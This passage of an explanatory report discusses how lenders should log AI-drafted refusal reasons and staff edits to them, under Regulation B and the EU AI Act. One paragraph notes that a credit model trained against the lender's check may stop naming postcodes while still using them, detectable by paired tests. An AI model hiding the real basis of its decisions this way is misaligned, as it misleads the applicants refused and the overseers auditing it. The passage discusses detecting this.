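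*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk of *narrative capture*, in which a summary replaces the facts it summarises. In the paper's example, a program finds three exceptions to an insurer's guidelines, an AI agent condenses them to "one material issue," and a junior underwriter approves the policy from the summary. If the insurer had kept only the summary, nobody could have compared it with the facts.

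Their remedy is to label facts, assertions and decisions separately. In the car lender's log, the inputs and computed contributions would be facts, and the refusal would be a decision. The draft reason and the employee's replacement would both be assertions, which a reviewer could compare with the computed contributions.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss repair episodes, changes of authority, points of human oversight and who owned the final decision. It proposes a log that explicitly includes them. "Repair episodes" probably refers to recovery from misunderstandings between people and AI systems, but an edited reason could be recorded under the same heading.

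### What the law requires lenders to keep

The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, part of Regulation B, sets the minimum for US lenders. For 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, a lender must keep the application, any recorded information "used in evaluating the application," and the written notice and reasons it sent. For business credit, the period is usually 12 months. A lender that knows it is under investigation must keep the material until the matter ends.

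A draft reason that the model wrote after refusing the applicant played no part in evaluating her, so this wording doesn't clearly cover it. If a person had read the draft before making the decision, the lender would probably have to keep it. The wording is broader for existing accounts, where the lender must keep "any written or recorded information concerning the adverse action," so it would almost certainly cover a saved draft if the lender had cut her credit limit instead of refusing a loan. The rule doesn't settle whether a draft counts as "recorded" if it existed only briefly in a program's memory.

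The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* requires even less of a lender that makes decisions mechanically. The lender may keep only the information it entered into the system instead of the complete application. The comment doesn't mention the model's version or the score, but an examiner who has only the inputs can't work out why the model rejected an applicant.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed them from August 2026. Four of the Act's articles are relevant to edited records.

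artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the logging duty, under which a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must help people to identify risks and monitor the system. A draft that names a barred factor is arguably such an event, but the article doesn't mention drafts or edits. It lists minimum contents, including the people who verified a result, only for certain biometric systems.

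activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires the provider of a system to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the organisation using the system a similar duty. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. If an employee edits the reasons in a separate letter-writing program, the AI system's logs may not include the edit.

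Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, according to the text on activeMind.legal. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that keeping a log is a separate duty. Article 26 adds that overseers need the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an organisation chart isn't enough to show this. The organisation needs to name the reviewer, state the reviewer's authority and the event that triggers intervention, and record what happens.

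| Rule | Does it clearly cover an overwritten draft? |
|---|---|
| 12 CFR 1002.12, new applications | No, unless somebody used the draft in evaluating the application |
| 12 CFR 1002.12, existing accounts | Almost certainly, if the lender recorded it |
| AI Act, Article 12 | No, though a draft that reveals a risk arguably belongs in the log |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No, because it concerns the power to intervene |
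| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Only if the system logged the draft automatically |

Compliance software may not detect that a log leaves out the AI's original output. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes a tool that checks whether logs are missing the system, time, input, output, operator or risk flags. A log that recorded the repaired letter as the output could have all of these fields.

### What a lender can do instead of repairing

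The most direct alternative is to block the letter and decide the case again, because this deals with the decision instead of its description. Blocking alone isn't enough, since the lender still owes the applicant an answer. A good log also helps the lender find other people in her position. If the effects of the model's factors add up, a program can subtract the postcode's contribution from every refused applicant's score and list those who would then fall to 0.8 or below. The lender can reopen those cases and leave the rest alone, which is a practical use for what Salas calls change provenance. If the factors interact, the lender has to rerun the model on each refused application.

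Some lenders could use a model whose reasons follow directly from the score, such as a traditional scorecard that adds points for each factor. The lender would still have to choose a reference applicant, but it wouldn't need a separate method to estimate which factors mattered. The model may predict less accurately, which the lender can measure on its own past loans. Bordt and colleagues favour models of this kind. Such models make the real reason easier to find, but they don't stop anyone from replacing it. The car lender's invented model is already this simple, and the employee still removed the postcode from the letter.

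Once the lender has the log, reporting repairs by cause takes little extra work. The report should count false reasons that were corrected separately from true reasons that were overwritten. A program should assign the causes by comparing each edit with the computed contributions, because the employees who made the edits may misjudge the causes. Someone should also check a sample of the drafts that passed, or the report will miss the six that gave false reasons.

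If the lender trains the model on its check, the number of overwritten true reasons may fall only because the model has stopped mentioning postcodes. Counterfactual tests on many paired applications can show whether the model still uses them. If 30 of 500 applications get a different decision when the lender changes only the postcode, the model is still using postcodes, whatever reasons its letters give.

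Paired tests are the best check on the others because they don't depend on anyone's honesty about the reasons. They show how a model behaves in general but don't explain every individual refusal. If a paired test counts as a self-test under Regulation B, the lender must keep records of its scope, method, results and any corrective action for 25 months.

### Cost, privacy and legal risk

Adding an entry to a log takes very little computing time. Nakrani measured about 22 millionths of a second per entry, compared with 0.24 millionths for a plain list. Setting up a log takes longer, and one team in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) needed about 32 person-hours to install a logging system for its language-model software. The MATRIX versions in Salas's policy test used 20% and 37% more model calls in total than the ordinary workflow.

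Staff time is probably the largest expense, and Salas didn't measure it. Ojewale and colleagues warn that a busy system can produce millions of records, so a lender needs software to select the few that deserve attention. The lender could save the full entry automatically for every case but ask people to read only the edited cases and a random sample of the others.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because the log contains applicants' financial details and shows what individual employees did. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimizing personal content, redacting text and recording who reads the log. AuditWeave can store a document's hash instead of the document, so that someone can later check whether a copy matches the original. That works for a payslip the lender keeps elsewhere, but not for a draft reason the lender has deleted, because nobody can read the reason from its hash. Hashing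 also does little to hide a short standard phrase, since anyone with the list of standard phrases can hash each one and look for a match.

The log in *Engaged AI Governance* identified the organisation using the software but not the individual overseer, and the paper notes that identifying the overseer could conflict with data privacy. A lender could record a staff number in the log and keep the names in a separate file that fewer people can read.

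Lawyers may object that the log creates evidence against the lender. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, and a file that shows employees repeatedly deleting "postcode" from letters could look like such evidence. But an inaccurate letter breaks the notice duty whether or not the lender logs the edit. Discarding drafts also wouldn't necessarily keep the practice secret, as the internal messages at Citibank show.

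The log can also help a lender that behaved well, by showing that it corrected false reasons and reopened cases that were decided on a barred factor. The objection does hold for a lender that keeps the log and ignores it, because the log would then show that the lender could have known about the problem. A lender should therefore give somebody the power to reopen decisions before it starts recording why employees edit them.

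Drafts can also be false. An auditor who assumed that every deleted reason was the real reason would be wrong about most of those in the invented review. The lender should keep each draft as a record of what the model wrote, next to the contributions or test results that show whether it was true. If a language model made the decision and nobody ran any tests, the draft is still worth keeping, but the auditor can't assume that either the draft or the edited letter gives the real reason.
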